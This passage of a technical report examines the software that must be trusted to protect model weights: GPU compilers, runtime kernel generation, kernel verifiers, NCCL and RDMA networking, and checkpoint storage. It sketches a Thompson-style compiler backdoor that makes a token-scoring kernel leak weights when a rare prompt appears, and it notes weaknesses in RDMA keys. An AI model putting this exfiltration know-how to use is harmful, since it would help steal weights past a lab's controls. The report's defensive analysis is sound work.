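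## Compilers and code generated while the system runs

A smaller driver changes how GPU kernels reach the chip, but a defender still has to trust whatever produced them.

### Where GPU kernels come from

Some kernels come already compiled from the chip maker. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix operations, is closed source and takes up hundreds of megabytes, largely because it has separate versions of its kernels for different chips, number formats and matrix sizes. AMD publishes the source code of its equivalent libraries.

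Programmers write other kernels by hand, in CUDA or in Triton, a Python-like language that handles some of the details. NVIDIA also offers CUTLASS, an open collection of templates for fast kernels.

A machine learning compiler, such as Google's XLA or PyTorch's TorchInductor, produces kernels from an ordinary description of the model. According to PyTorch, TorchInductor can autotune a matrix multiplication by timing versions from Triton, CUTLASS and cuBLAS and keeping the fastest.

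Language models write kernels too. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Downing (2026) reports that Claude wrote almost all the kernels when Anthropic moved one model's prompt processing to AMD's MI355X. The job took about three days, and Anthropic said such work used to take up to a year.

### One operation, from Python to machine code

Llama's feed-forward step multiplies silu(a) by b, entry by entry, where a and b come from two matrix multiplications. In PyTorch this is one short line of Python. If the programmer uses torch.compile, PyTorch's compiling function, the line goes through six steps on an NVIDIA GPU:

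1. Dynamo, a part of PyTorch, reads Python's internal instructions and records the operations in a graph.
2. TorchInductor combines the operations into one kernel and writes it in Triton.
3. Triton decides which threads handle which numbers. It uses MLIR for this and passes the result to LLVM, the compiler toolkit that tinygrad's developers want to remove.
4. LLVM optimizes the code and translates it into PTX, an assembly language that works across many NVIDIA chips.
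5. NVIDIA's closed assembler, ptxas, turns the PTX into machine code for one type of GPU.
6. The driver loads the machine code.

The second step is the main reason to use a compiler here. When silu and the multiplication run separately, silu reads a and writes its result, then the multiplication reads that result and b and writes the answer. That takes five memory transfers, while the combined kernel needs three. For 200 tokens in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, each transfer moves 200 × 11,008 × 2 bytes, or 4.4 MB, so the total falls from 22 MB to 13 MB.

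These are the largest pieces of software involved:

| Software | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | At least 821,000 lines of C and C++ | OpenNN's count of three folders |
| MLIR | 950,000 lines | ChatGPT's estimate |
| LLVM's core | Probably over a million lines | Rough estimate |
| ptxas 13.0 | 37.7 MB, 40,185 functions | Closed binary |

*Source lines of code*, by the makers of the rival framework OpenNN, leaves tests, third-party libraries and all Python out of its count of PyTorch. Dynamo and TorchInductor are mostly Python, so the count misses most of the code that handles this operation and includes a lot of unrelated code. A count of the whole LLVM project would also be misleading, because it would include the 3.07 million lines of clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, which Triton doesn't need.

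The figures for ptxas come from *Binary Layout*, part of an outsider's effort to reverse-engineer ptxas. If the functions in ptxas average 20 lines, it has about 800,000 lines. The whole path would then have more than three million lines, though most of them are for other operations and other chips.

Writing the kernel in CUDA avoids the first four steps but adds another closed compiler, which *CICC v13.0* describes as a 60 MB program with 80,562 functions, built on LLVM. That compiler's output still goes through ptxas.

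A reviewer can't easily skip all this and read the finished machine code instead. Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) describe NVIDIA's machine language as largely undocumented and a significant barrier to security audits.

### A backdoor that isn't in the source

A compiler never needs to see the weights, but it decides what the kernels do with them.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to hide a backdoor in a program whose source code looks innocent. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, changed a C compiler so that it added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes when it compiled its own source. After compiling the compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source, and every later compiler built with the infected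 one would still contain them.

Thompson really did this. *Trusting Trust* (thaliaarchi) recounts that a colleague discovered it because a small mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Criminals have since used simpler versions, such as a 2009 virus that spread through the Delphi compiler (jpluimers, 2016, *Ken Thompson*).

An infected compiler could do something similar to the kernel that scores the next token. The kernel would work normally until a prompt contained a rare sequence, and then give the highest scores to tokens that encoded part of the weights. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, each token can carry almost 15 bits. Sending 500 GB would take about 267 billion tokens, or roughly six days for 10,000 accounts receiving 50 tokens per second each. The attacker could send the prompts and collect the output through ordinary customer accounts, although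 monitoring might detect so much strange output.

### A compiler bug at Anthropic

Compilers also change programs by accident. *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson's remark that his modification would have been a compiler bug if it had not been deliberate.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a bug. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing Claude's next token. On Google's TPUs, the AI chips that run some of Anthropic's models, this code triggered an existing bug in XLA. The code used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned the wrong ones. Whether it failed depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

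The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic thought it had probably affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Engineers withdrew the new code from Haiku on September 4 and from Opus on September 12. They couldn't reproduce the problem on Sonnet but withdrew the code there too. Anthropic then switched to an exact method with higher-precision arithmetic and worked with the XLA team on a fix. Two unrelated bugs, a routing error and a server misconfiguration, were causing bad answers in the same weeks, which made users' reports confusing (InfoQ, 2025).

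The bug didn't endanger the weights, but a reviewer who read only Anthropic's own code could not have found it. It lasted ten days even though it was visibly making answers worse. A deliberate change triggered only by one rare prompt would probably last much longer.

### Compiling beside the weights

A lab can compile kernels beforehand and send only the machine code to its servers. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* describes the cubin, a file that holds this code and that the driver loads when the program runs. If a program contains only PTX, the driver has to finish the compilation on the server, so a lab that wants no compiler there must ship cubins for its exact type of GPU.

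Many engines instead use just-in-time compilation, generating machine code as the server starts or while it handles requests. vLLM compiles models with torch.compile by default. DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library of matrix multiplications, compiles all its kernels just in time. FlashInfer compiles any kernel it doesn't have ready-made, and Mini-SGLang and tinygrad also compile while they run.

They do this because a kernel is faster when it is compiled for one exact use. When the size of a table is fixed, for example, the compiler can leave out checks for running past the edge. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) fix the table sizes, the number of threads and the type of GPU for every kernel they compile. A general library can't include a version for every combination. Five sizes of attention head, four number formats, three cache layouts and three generations of GPU would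 require 180 versions of one kernel, of which a typical user needs one or two. Autotuning also works best on the user's own hardware.

Generating code while the system runs puts millions of lines of compiler code on the machines that hold the weights, usually with Python and a folder of saved kernels. An intruder who can change a file in that folder can change what the GPU runs. Allowing only signed code to run does little to prevent this, because engineers sign the compiler before the kernels exist. The compiler itself may also change while it runs. Since version 3.7, PyTorch's edition of Triton can load extra compiler stages at that point, and any of these can rewrite a kernel.

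### Compiling somewhere else

A lab that serves one model on one type of GPU knows in advance nearly everything the compiler needs. It can compile and tune the kernels on a separate machine, sign them and copy them to the servers. That machine needs the same type of GPU for tuning, but it can use random numbers in place of the model's weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers already run without generating new machine code.

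The number of tokens in a batch still varies. The lab could compile kernels only for batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, and fill any empty places with zeros, which would take nine versions of each kernel. A batch of 130 tokens would run as a batch of 256. On an H100, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic up to about 214 tokens, so the 126 extra places make a matrix multiplication only about 20% slower in theory. A tenth version for 192 tokens would avoid that slowdown. If the model needs ten kinds of kernel, the lab has about 100 to sign. It also has to repeat the work for each new type of GPU, and can't change a kernel on a busy server without going through the whole process.

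The compiler stays in the trusted code base, but customers' requests no longer reach the machine it runs on. An attacker has to compromise the build machine or the compiler's supplier.

Reproducible builds help protect against a compromised build machine, because two teams can build the software on separate machines and compare the results, so an attacker has to alter both. Autotuning can make the builds differ, because small differences in timing can lead the two machines to choose different kernels. The lab therefore has to save the chosen settings and treat them as part of the source.

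This doesn't detect a backdoor in a compiler that both teams use, but diverse double-compiling can. In this method, developed by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler, a team builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the final file matches the suspect compiler exactly, the suspect compiler contains no Thompson-style backdoor unless the unrelated compiler has the same one. A lab could try this with LLVM, but not with ptxas, because NVIDIA doesn't publish its source. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's warning that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels, such as the assembler.

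### Proving that a kernel is right

A lab could avoid trusting most of the compiler if it could prove that the output was correct. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) compares two approaches. The first, a verified compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it compiles keeps its meaning. CompCert is a verified compiler for C, and researchers have since verified part of the process of compiling tensor programs. The proofs take a lot of work, and users have to adopt a separate set of tools. The second approach, translation validation, checks each output against its input, regardless of how the compiler produced the output.

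Translation validation suits a lab that wants to keep its existing compiler, and it works equally well on kernels written by an AI model. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta works out a formula for each output of two kernels and tries to prove that the formulas are equal for all inputs. Such a proof would rule out a backdoor triggered by one rare input sequence, which tests on random inputs would almost certainly miss.

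Costa and colleagues used Volta while GPT-6 Astra translated Triton kernels directly into PTX, replacing both Triton's compiler and LLVM. The table shows the best speeds on NVIDIA's B200, relative to Triton's output. In the middle column, every kernel had to pass the original version of Volta.

| Kernel | With a proof | With tests only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple nonlinear function | 1.00 | 1.00 |
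| Matrix times vector | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix times matrix | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Requiring a proof made the most important operation, matrix multiplication, about four times slower, because Volta didn't support the newer instructions that make Blackwell fast. After Costa and colleagues added support for them, Volta could check the unrestricted versions of ten of the twelve common kernels and six of ten from recent papers. The additions increased the code that Volta's users have to trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000, which is still far less code than the compilers it could replace contain. Volta can also run on a machine that doesn't hold the model's weights.

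*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) also looked for timing errors. Modern kernels load one block of numbers while multiplying another, so a missing wait can let the kernel read a result before it is ready. SentryWard checked 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, verified 105 in a median of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible problems. Some of these led to fixes in CUTLASS, FlashInfer and vLLM. One flawed kernel, from DeepSeek's FlashMLA library, had passed all 1,534 of its tests, but 637 of them failed when Wu and colleagues added an artificial delay at the weak point.

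A defender needs slightly more than these checkers are designed to prove. To catch a kernel that computes the right result but also copies the weights elsewhere, the checker must reject every write outside the approved areas. Both tools also treat the GPU's rounded arithmetic as exact. In exact arithmetic, (x + w) − w is always x, but on a GPU the result can differ from x by a rounding error that reveals something about w. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, which addresses this problem, notes that earlier methods can't decide whether two compiled GPU kernels produce bit-for-bit identical results.

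Both tools check PTX, so ptxas, which translates PTX into machine code, must still be trusted too. An independent project, *basalt sass*, has begun to check that last step. It checks whether instructions in NVIDIA's machine code wait long enough for each other, and reports no errors in 2,762 kernels from shipped libraries. This doesn't prove that the machine code does what the PTX specifies.

Other researchers are making the compilers themselves easier to trust. *Teal* (Chandran, Calotoiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that takes a programmer's plan for using a chip's instructions and, before generating any code, proves that the plan never reads outside a table, mixes up the layout of numbers or breaks the chip's rules for waiting. Its matrix multiplications ran at 0.83 to 1.36 times the speed of hand-optimized libraries. The proof covers only the plan, so a bug in the last stages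 of the compiler could still produce a bad kernel. *TensorRight* (2025) automates proofs that rules for rewriting graphs of tensor operations are correct. Tinygrad's compiler relies on similar rules.

### A compiler small enough to read

Tinygrad's developers are trying to replace LLVM with a small amount of their own code. In July 2025 geohot described LLVM as the only outside code tinygrad needed to drive AMD's RDNA3 consumer chips, and planned to remove it in a year or two. In December the work was just beginning. LLVM chooses the machine instructions, decides which register holds each number and encodes the instructions, so the replacement has to do all three.

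If it can do so within the planned 20,000 lines, one team could read the entire path from a Python tensor to AMD's machine code. AMD is also developing Loom, a compiler that doesn't use LLVM, according to the forum post *Lowering to Loom IR for AMDGPU codegen*. On NVIDIA's chips, the same approach requires working out an undocumented machine language. This may be feasible, since *basalt sass* discarded NVIDIA's timing information for 439 kernels, calculated its own and got identical outputs from all of them.

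A new compiler will have bugs that LLVM's developers fixed years ago, because programmers have tested LLVM on an enormous amount of software. It will probably also produce slower code at first. A small compiler helps most when it has to run on the same machine as the weights. A lab that compiles on a separate machine and checks the output may not need one.

### One frozen model or code that changes every day

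All these methods are easier to use for serving than for training. devnull.land's *AMD-specific fork of llama.cpp* (2026) describes a rapid increase in engines written for one model and one type of chip, mostly by AI. It also gives a reason to check these engines, because one of them, Strata, runs faster partly by favouring experts that are already in the GPU's memory over those the model would have chosen. Comparing Strata's outputs with those of a plain reference program would reveal the change. PyTorch (2026) says most kernel authors already maintain such a reference, which an equivalence checker also needs.

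SentryWard failed to verify 84 of its 189 configurations, or 44%. As a rough estimate, a lab with 100 serving kernels would therefore have to examine about 44 of them by hand, and would not have to repeat this until the model or the chip changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers each change five training kernels a day. Checking those 1,000 kernels would take one machine only about four hours, but people would have to look at about 440 of them every day, and researchers would have to wait for approval before trying an idea. Better checkers would reduce that number. AI reviewers could help too, though the lab would then have to trust them.

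Training also needs a backward pass, which PyTorch normally derives automatically. PyTorch's developers complain that in large runs this hides most of the computation from the programmer. They expect coding agents to make it practical to write training steps out in full, which would let reviewers read that computation. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* proves 48 theorems about the gradients that training uses. Its programs still go through IREE, a compiler that has not been proved correct, so the project checks the resulting gradients against three independent calculations.

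A lab could freeze the kernels for a long training run, since most such runs repeat the same operations for weeks. It would have to finish the checks before the run began, and a fix halfway through would require either new checks while thousands of GPUs sat idle or an exception to the rule.

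## Communication libraries and networks in large-scale training

The arithmetic of training takes little more code than the arithmetic of serving, even without a compiler like tinygrad's. In April 2024, Karpathy followed llama2.c with a training program, *llm.c*. Its early README describes about 1,000 lines of C that train GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on a CPU.

Karpathy wrote a backward function by hand for each kind of layer instead of having PyTorch derive the gradients automatically. The program calls these functions in reverse order after the forward pass, so it has to keep every layer's intermediate values until then. In the README's example, a batch of only 256 tokens produces 73 million of these values for a model with 124 million weights.

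The optimizer, a widely used one called Adam, then adjusts each weight w using its slope g:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − r × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the slope, v is a running average of its square, r is the step size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An extra correction matters only in the early steps. Dividing by √v evens out the steps across weights. With r = 0.0001, a weight whose slope stays at 100 and one whose slope stays at 0.01 both move by about 0.0001 per step. The update takes only a few lines of code.

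Karpathy's *microgpt*, from February 2026, is a 200-line Python program that calculates its own gradients, trains a tiny model on a list of names and generates new names. Its only imports are three of Python's standard modules. Karpathy wrote that everything the program leaves out is "just efficiency."

Efficiency matters a great deal, though. On a MacBook, the C program processed about 190 tokens per second, so training on 10 billion tokens would take around 20 months. According to its README, this is too slow to train GPT-2 from scratch, and the example only fine-tunes OpenAI's trained weights.

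The GPU version of llm.c is faster than the CPU version but needs more outside code. A copy of *train_gpt2.cu* from mid-2024 has 1,881 lines and uses 18 other files from the project, as well as NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library. To run on several GPUs, it also uses MPI, an older system for programs that span many machines, and NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. This version can divide Adam's running averages among the GPUs, but every GPU still needs all the weights and gradients. If each weight and each gradient takes two bytes, a 288 GB chip could hold at most 72 billion weights and their gradients, with no room for anything else.

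### Why training can't stay in one rack

A forward pass does about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass does about twice as many, which gives a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Leading labs rarely publish these numbers for their latest models. For a model with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 NVL running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 3,500 years. A real run is of the same order of magnitude. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) cites 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about 2,400 GPU-years.

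A rack of 72 GPUs, each five times as fast as that H100, would take nearly ten years. To finish in 90 days, a lab would need about 39 such racks, and a model that took ten times as much computation would need ten times as many. A rack can hold several copies of a model for serving, but training a frontier model requires sending data between racks, so the fixed exchange that works between neighbouring GPUs isn't enough.

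Most large runs use data parallelism, in which several groups of GPUs each train a complete copy of the model on different text and average their gradients after every step. In the fully sharded version, the GPUs in a group divide up the weights, then collect each layer's weights from one another just before they need them, an operation called an all-gather.

### What NCCL does

NCCL's source code is public, but its manual leaves much of how it works unexplained. In *Demystifying NCCL*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) worked this out from the code. When a job starts, NCCL detects how the GPUs, CPUs and network cards are connected and arranges the GPUs in rings and trees. For each operation, it then chooses which algorithm to use, how to package the data, and how many parallel channels to use.

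A ring uses the links efficiently, but with 1,024 GPUs an all-reduce takes 2,046 steps. In a tree, the sums travel up to one GPU and the total travels back down, which takes about 20 steps. At 6 microseconds per step, the delays total 12 milliseconds for the ring and 0.12 milliseconds for the tree. NCCL therefore tends to use trees for small messages and rings for large ones. It runs two trees at once because a single tree would leave the GPUs at the bottom underused.

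There are three ways to package the data:

| Protocol | How the receiver knows data is ready | Delay per step | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Waits for a whole chunk to arrive | 6 µs | Nearly all |
| LL | A 4-byte flag with every 4 bytes of data | 1 µs | 25–50% |
| LL128 | An 8-byte flag with every 120 bytes of data | 2 µs | About 95% |

The LL128 protocol corrupts data on hardware that can split or reorder a 128-byte write, so NCCL needs code to avoid it there. NCCL also needs code for several transports. Inside a machine it can copy directly between GPUs or go through main memory, and between machines it can use ordinary network connections or RDMA (remote direct memory access).

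Cloud companies can change some of this behaviour with plugins, and Google Cloud distributes one as prebuilt binaries. A plugin runs inside the training process and has the same privileges, so a malicious one could read the weights. Plugins also have bugs. According to Zheng, NVIDIA's own inspector plugin has crashed production training runs. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.3* lists fixes for a deadlock and a memory error in that plugin.

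Zheng instead allows only small programs that a verifier has checked before loading. The verifier accepted seven safe test programs and rejected seven unsafe ones. However, the system compiles approved programs with LLVM inside the training process, so making a few hundred lines of plugin code safer adds a very large compiler to the process that holds the weights.

A team could review NCCL, though the library alone exceeds Hotz's 25,000-line budget for the whole stack. Debian counts 37,122 lines of C and C++ in version 2.22.3, about 3% of the size of NVIDIA's kernel modules. That count excludes NCCL's tests, which NVIDIA keeps in a separate repository. RCCL, AMD's equivalent, is about the same size, with 40,074 lines in version 5.4.3.

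The current count is probably higher. NVIDIA's library has reached version 2.31. AMD's *Device-Initiated Communication* lists two communication methods added since version 2.28, one of which lets GPUs start network transfers themselves.

### Meta's version for 100,000 GPUs

Meta found that NCCL needed many changes for its largest clusters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCLX, which Meta built for Llama 4. The cluster covers several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack.

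With 96,000 GPUs, NCCL needed more than four minutes to set up a job's connections. NCCLX did this up to 11 times faster. In early experiments, NCCL also used about 10 GB of each GPU's memory. Meta roughly halved its memory use by allocating buffers only when a job needed them. Training steps also became up to 12% faster.

NCCLX keeps NCCL and adds a second transport system, so its trusted code base is larger than NCCL's. Meta also had to change PyTorch's memory allocator and start-up code. NCCLX depends on those changes, but a count of the communication library's code would not include them.

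### How one machine writes into another's memory

Large clusters use RDMA because passing every message through two operating systems would be too slow. A transfer from one GPU to another works like this:

1. The receiving program registers a region of GPU memory with its network card. The driver looks up the region's physical addresses and pins them so that they can't change.
2. The program gets an access key for the region. The registration also determines whether other machines may read the region, write to it, or both.
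3. The receiver sends the address and key to the sender.
4. A thread on the sending machine's processor puts a write request in its network card's queue, with the address and key.
5. The sending card reads the data directly from its own GPU's memory and sends it.
6. The receiving card checks the key and writes the data directly into the other GPU's memory. The operating system on that machine isn't involved.
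7. A short notification tells the receiving program that the data is complete.

Registering memory usually takes between hundreds of microseconds and a few milliseconds, but Si and colleagues saw it take as long as 100 milliseconds. Programs therefore register memory once and reuse it, so a key can stay valid for a long time.

RDMA transfers bypass the operating system, so its firewall and access rules can't stop a bad one, and the main protection is the receiving card's check. Standard RDMA keys have only 32 bits, and ordinary RDMA traffic isn't encrypted. Security studies have found that some cards generated keys in predictable patterns, and that an attacker able to send raw packets on the network could sometimes insert forged requests into other machines' connections. Such an attacker must already be inside the network, so these flaws matter most after a first break-in.

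How much data a stolen key exposes depends on which memory the program registered. NCCL normally copies data through its own small buffers, so a key gives access only to data passing through them. This copying can double the transfer time between two machines. Meta's system avoids it by registering the memory that holds the model's data. For tensor parallelism, each GPU also sets aside a region of memory and gives its address and key to every other GPU in the group. A defender would probably prefer NCCL's slower method, with keys that allow only writing. An intruder could then still sabotage the run, but couldn't use a key to read the weights.

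An intruder on one training machine may be able to copy the whole model without misusing RDMA, because in a fully sharded run with no other kind of splitting, every GPU collects every layer during each step. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, 810 GB passes through each machine every few seconds. Splitting the layers among machines reduces how much of the model each one receives, but the lab still has to trust thousands of machines, each with its own operating system and drivers.

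A training cluster's security also depends on its network cards, because they can read GPU memory and run firmware that customers can't inspect. Unless the cards encrypt the traffic between them, a compromised switch can copy any weights that pass through it.

NCCL also uses ordinary network connections to coordinate a job. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.7* fixed a bug that let an outside connection request freeze one of its threads. The freeze could stall a run without revealing any weights, but the bug shows that code written for a trusted network doesn't always handle unexpected input well.

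### A run on 8,192 GPUs

Microsoft's MLPerf run in June 2026 used such a network. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes 128 racks training Llama 3.1 405B. Inside a rack, NVIDIA's NVLink gives each GPU 1,800 GB per second. Between racks, each GPU gets 100 GB per second through NVIDIA's network cards and Ethernet switches, using a system called Multipath Reliable Connection.

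Microsoft kept the most urgent exchanges inside the racks, where the links are 18 times as fast. Most of the traffic between racks came from averaging gradients. If each copy of the model occupied 64 GPUs, each GPU would hold 12.7 GB of gradients, at two bytes per gradient, and would send about 25 GB in a ring all-reduce. Sending that much at 100 GB per second would take a quarter of a second, a fifth of the 1.27-second training step.

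Microsoft's GPUs spent only about 20 milliseconds per step waiting for the network between racks. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the GPUs can send that layer's gradients while they calculate those of earlier layers. Increasing the number of GPUs from 7,168 to 8,192, with the same work per GPU, hardly changed the step time.

The steady timing suggests that the same machines can repeat the same exchanges without constant adjustment, which could allow simpler communication code. But Microsoft's run lasted only about seven minutes. Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and at the same failure rate per GPU, Microsoft's run had only about a 2% chance of an interruption.

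### What a minimal version would need

A lab that trains one model on one cluster already knows how its GPUs are connected, so it could hard-code that layout and remove the code that detects it. It could also use only RDMA between machines, drop the plugins, and choose the algorithm and message size in advance.

Part of Meta's NCCLX supports this approach. It averages gradients between groups using only a ring algorithm, with a fixed chunk size of 8 MB. In benchmarks, the ring was about as fast as NCCL's all-reduce and used half as many blocks of GPU threads.

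But one algorithm probably isn't enough for the whole job. Meta's groups have about 4,000 GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 has only about 25 groups, and a ring of 25 is short. The all-gathers inside a group can involve many more GPUs. With 512, a ring needs 511 steps, each slowed by the distance between racks. Recursive doubling, in which pairs of GPUs swap everything they have collected so far, needs nine. Meta added this and similar algorithms because the ring was too slow. *PAT* (2025) presents NVIDIA's alternative and says that the algorithm's complexity is high but could probably come down.

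These are rough estimates for a minimal library:

| Part | Estimated lines |
|---|---|
| Exchanges within a rack | 500 to 2,000 |
| RDMA for one type of network card | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Ring, recursive doubling and direct sends between racks | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Start-up from a fixed list of machines | 500 to 1,000 |

The estimated total is 3,000 to 7,000 lines, at most about a fifth of NCCL 2.22.3. *HOCCL* (2026) makes this seem plausible, since its core moves communication work off the GPU's computing units in slightly over 3,000 lines. But it extends NCCL and reuses much of its code. The estimate also excludes the network card's driver and firmware, which would be much harder for a lab to shrink.

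### What failures and new jobs put back

A fixed list of machines becomes wrong as soon as one of them breaks. Interruptions to Llama 3's training occurred about every 2.8 hours on average. With 100,000 GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, they would occur every 27 minutes. If all the GPUs had to stop and spend four minutes reconnecting each time, the lab would lose about 15% of its computing time, not counting the time to reload the last checkpoint.

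Meta avoids most of these full stops. When a machine fails, its group of about 4,000 GPUs drops out and can rejoin after a repair, while the other groups continue training. This requires a coordinator program, a separate network channel, timeouts for every exchange and a way to rebuild the ring during the run. NCCL has been adding similar features, and NVIDIA's manual now lists functions to shrink and grow a group of GPUs.

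The coordinator is security-sensitive because any machine that joins the run has to receive the current weights. An attacker who controls the coordinator might be able to add their own machine and obtain them. The lab could prevent this by letting the coordinator choose only from a signed list of spare machines, which would take little code.

Finding faulty hardware also takes software. When one network card stops sending, every GPU is soon waiting, so the fault seems to be everywhere. Meta's library records when each operation starts and finishes, and a separate program works out which one stalled first. When an 8,000-GPU job kept restarting, this analysis led engineers to a single faulty card. The analysis program can run on a machine that doesn't hold the model's weights, but the recording code has to stay in the library.

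Training jobs also change. A new model may need its layers divided up differently, and mixture-of-experts models send amounts of data that vary from step to step. Researchers run many smaller experiments on whatever GPUs are free. A lab could let them use NCCL for these experiments and keep the minimal library for the long training run whose weights it most wants to protect. Its most expensive job would then depend on its least-tested communication code, unless the lab also required researchers to use the minimal library for some experiments.

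## Schedulers, checkpoints and storage in training

When a machine fails, the communication library can drop it from the run, but other software has to find a replacement, start the training program on it and restore the failed machine's share of the model. A scheduler decides which programs run on which machines, and checkpoints hold the weights and training state that the run resumes from. A thief could use either to reach the weights without tampering with the training code.

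### How often a large run fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training over 54 days, of which 47 were planned, for jobs such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected ones, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

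Meta has since reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with GPU memory now the most common cause (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

If one GPU, along with its share of the server and network, interrupts a run every m days on average, then N GPUs interrupt it every m/N days. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, so m is 16,384 × 54 / 419, or about 2,100 days. The table uses the same calculation for Meta's newer figures, assuming eight GPUs per server.

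| Source of the rate | One GPU | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 5.8 years | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 9.5 years | 5.1 hours | 50 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 years | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |

Meta's largest cluster, in the last row, apparently fails almost three times as often per GPU as the 32,000-GPU job in the row above, perhaps because the equipment is newer or the network more complicated. Other clusters fail even more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on only 1,024 GPUs, which works out at less than a year between failures for each GPU.

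### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save stops training for c seconds, the run saves every T seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average. A failure costs half an interval of work on average, so

share of time lost ≈ c/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when T = √(2cM).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 30 to 60 seconds for saving a 70-billion-weight model if all the GPUs wait, and less than a second if the copying happens in the background. With a failure every 30 minutes and a 30-second save, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 1,800) seconds, or about five and a half minutes, and the run loses 18% of its time. If a save takes one second, the best interval is one minute and the loss is about 3%.

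Restarting takes longer than either. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous run on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, ten-minute restarts would leave only 44% of the time for training.

As with its communication library, Meta restarts only the group of GPUs that failed. The replacement group copies its state from a healthy group, which cuts the stall to three minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. Meta then needs storage only to restart the whole system, so it saves a checkpoint there every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

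This leaves fewer copies in storage but adds another way to reach the weights. Healthy machines copy their state from the GPU to main memory, and the recovering machines fetch it over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, which has no encryption of its own. In effect, thousands of training machines run a web server that provides parts of the model. *BitSnap* (2025) describes another way to recover quickly, by keeping several recent checkpoints in memory, which also creates more copies to protect.

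### Fifteen terabytes at a time

A checkpoint is much bigger than the finished model. The program can recalculate the gradients, so it needs to save only 14 of the 16 bytes per weight that the common training recipe uses. A trillion weights take 14 TB, or 16 TB with the gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts only 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for its 70-billion-weight model, because the program can also recreate the working weights by rounding the optimizer's more precise copy.

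A run that saves a checkpoint of about 15 TB every 33 minutes for 90 days writes about 3,900 checkpoints, or 58,000 TB in all. A lab would normally delete most of them but has reasons to keep some. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports 360 saved checkpoints for an open 65-billion-weight model. A thief needs only the weights from one late checkpoint, which take up 2 TB of the 15 before any compression.

### From the GPU to the evaluation job

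*Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes the first four steps below, which are the usual way of saving in PyTorch. The remaining steps typically follow.

1. At the end of a training step, the program sets aside space in the host computer's main memory.
2. The GPU driver copies the weights and optimizer state there.
3. PyTorch serializes them, which means turning its data structures into a sequence of bytes.
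4. The operating system's file-system client writes the bytes to a local drive or sends them over the network.
5. Storage servers write them to disk, usually with a second copy in case a disk fails.
6. A conversion program reads the pieces that different GPUs saved, drops the optimizer state and joins the weights into a file that an inference engine can load.
7. Evaluation jobs load that file and test the model, while training continues.

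Faster systems overlap these steps. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes one that starts the next training step before the copying finishes. This works because the forward and backward passes only read the weights, which stay the same until the optimizer runs.

If the lab encrypts nothing, all of these programs handle plaintext weights:

| Stage | Programs | If the training machine encrypts first |
|---|---|---|
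| Copying to main memory | Training program, PyTorch, GPU driver, operating system | Plaintext |
| Sending the file | File-system client, network card firmware, switches | Encrypted |
| Storage | Storage servers, replication and backup programs | Encrypted |
| Conversion | Conversion program and its libraries | Plaintext |
| Evaluation | Inference engine and everything below it | Plaintext |
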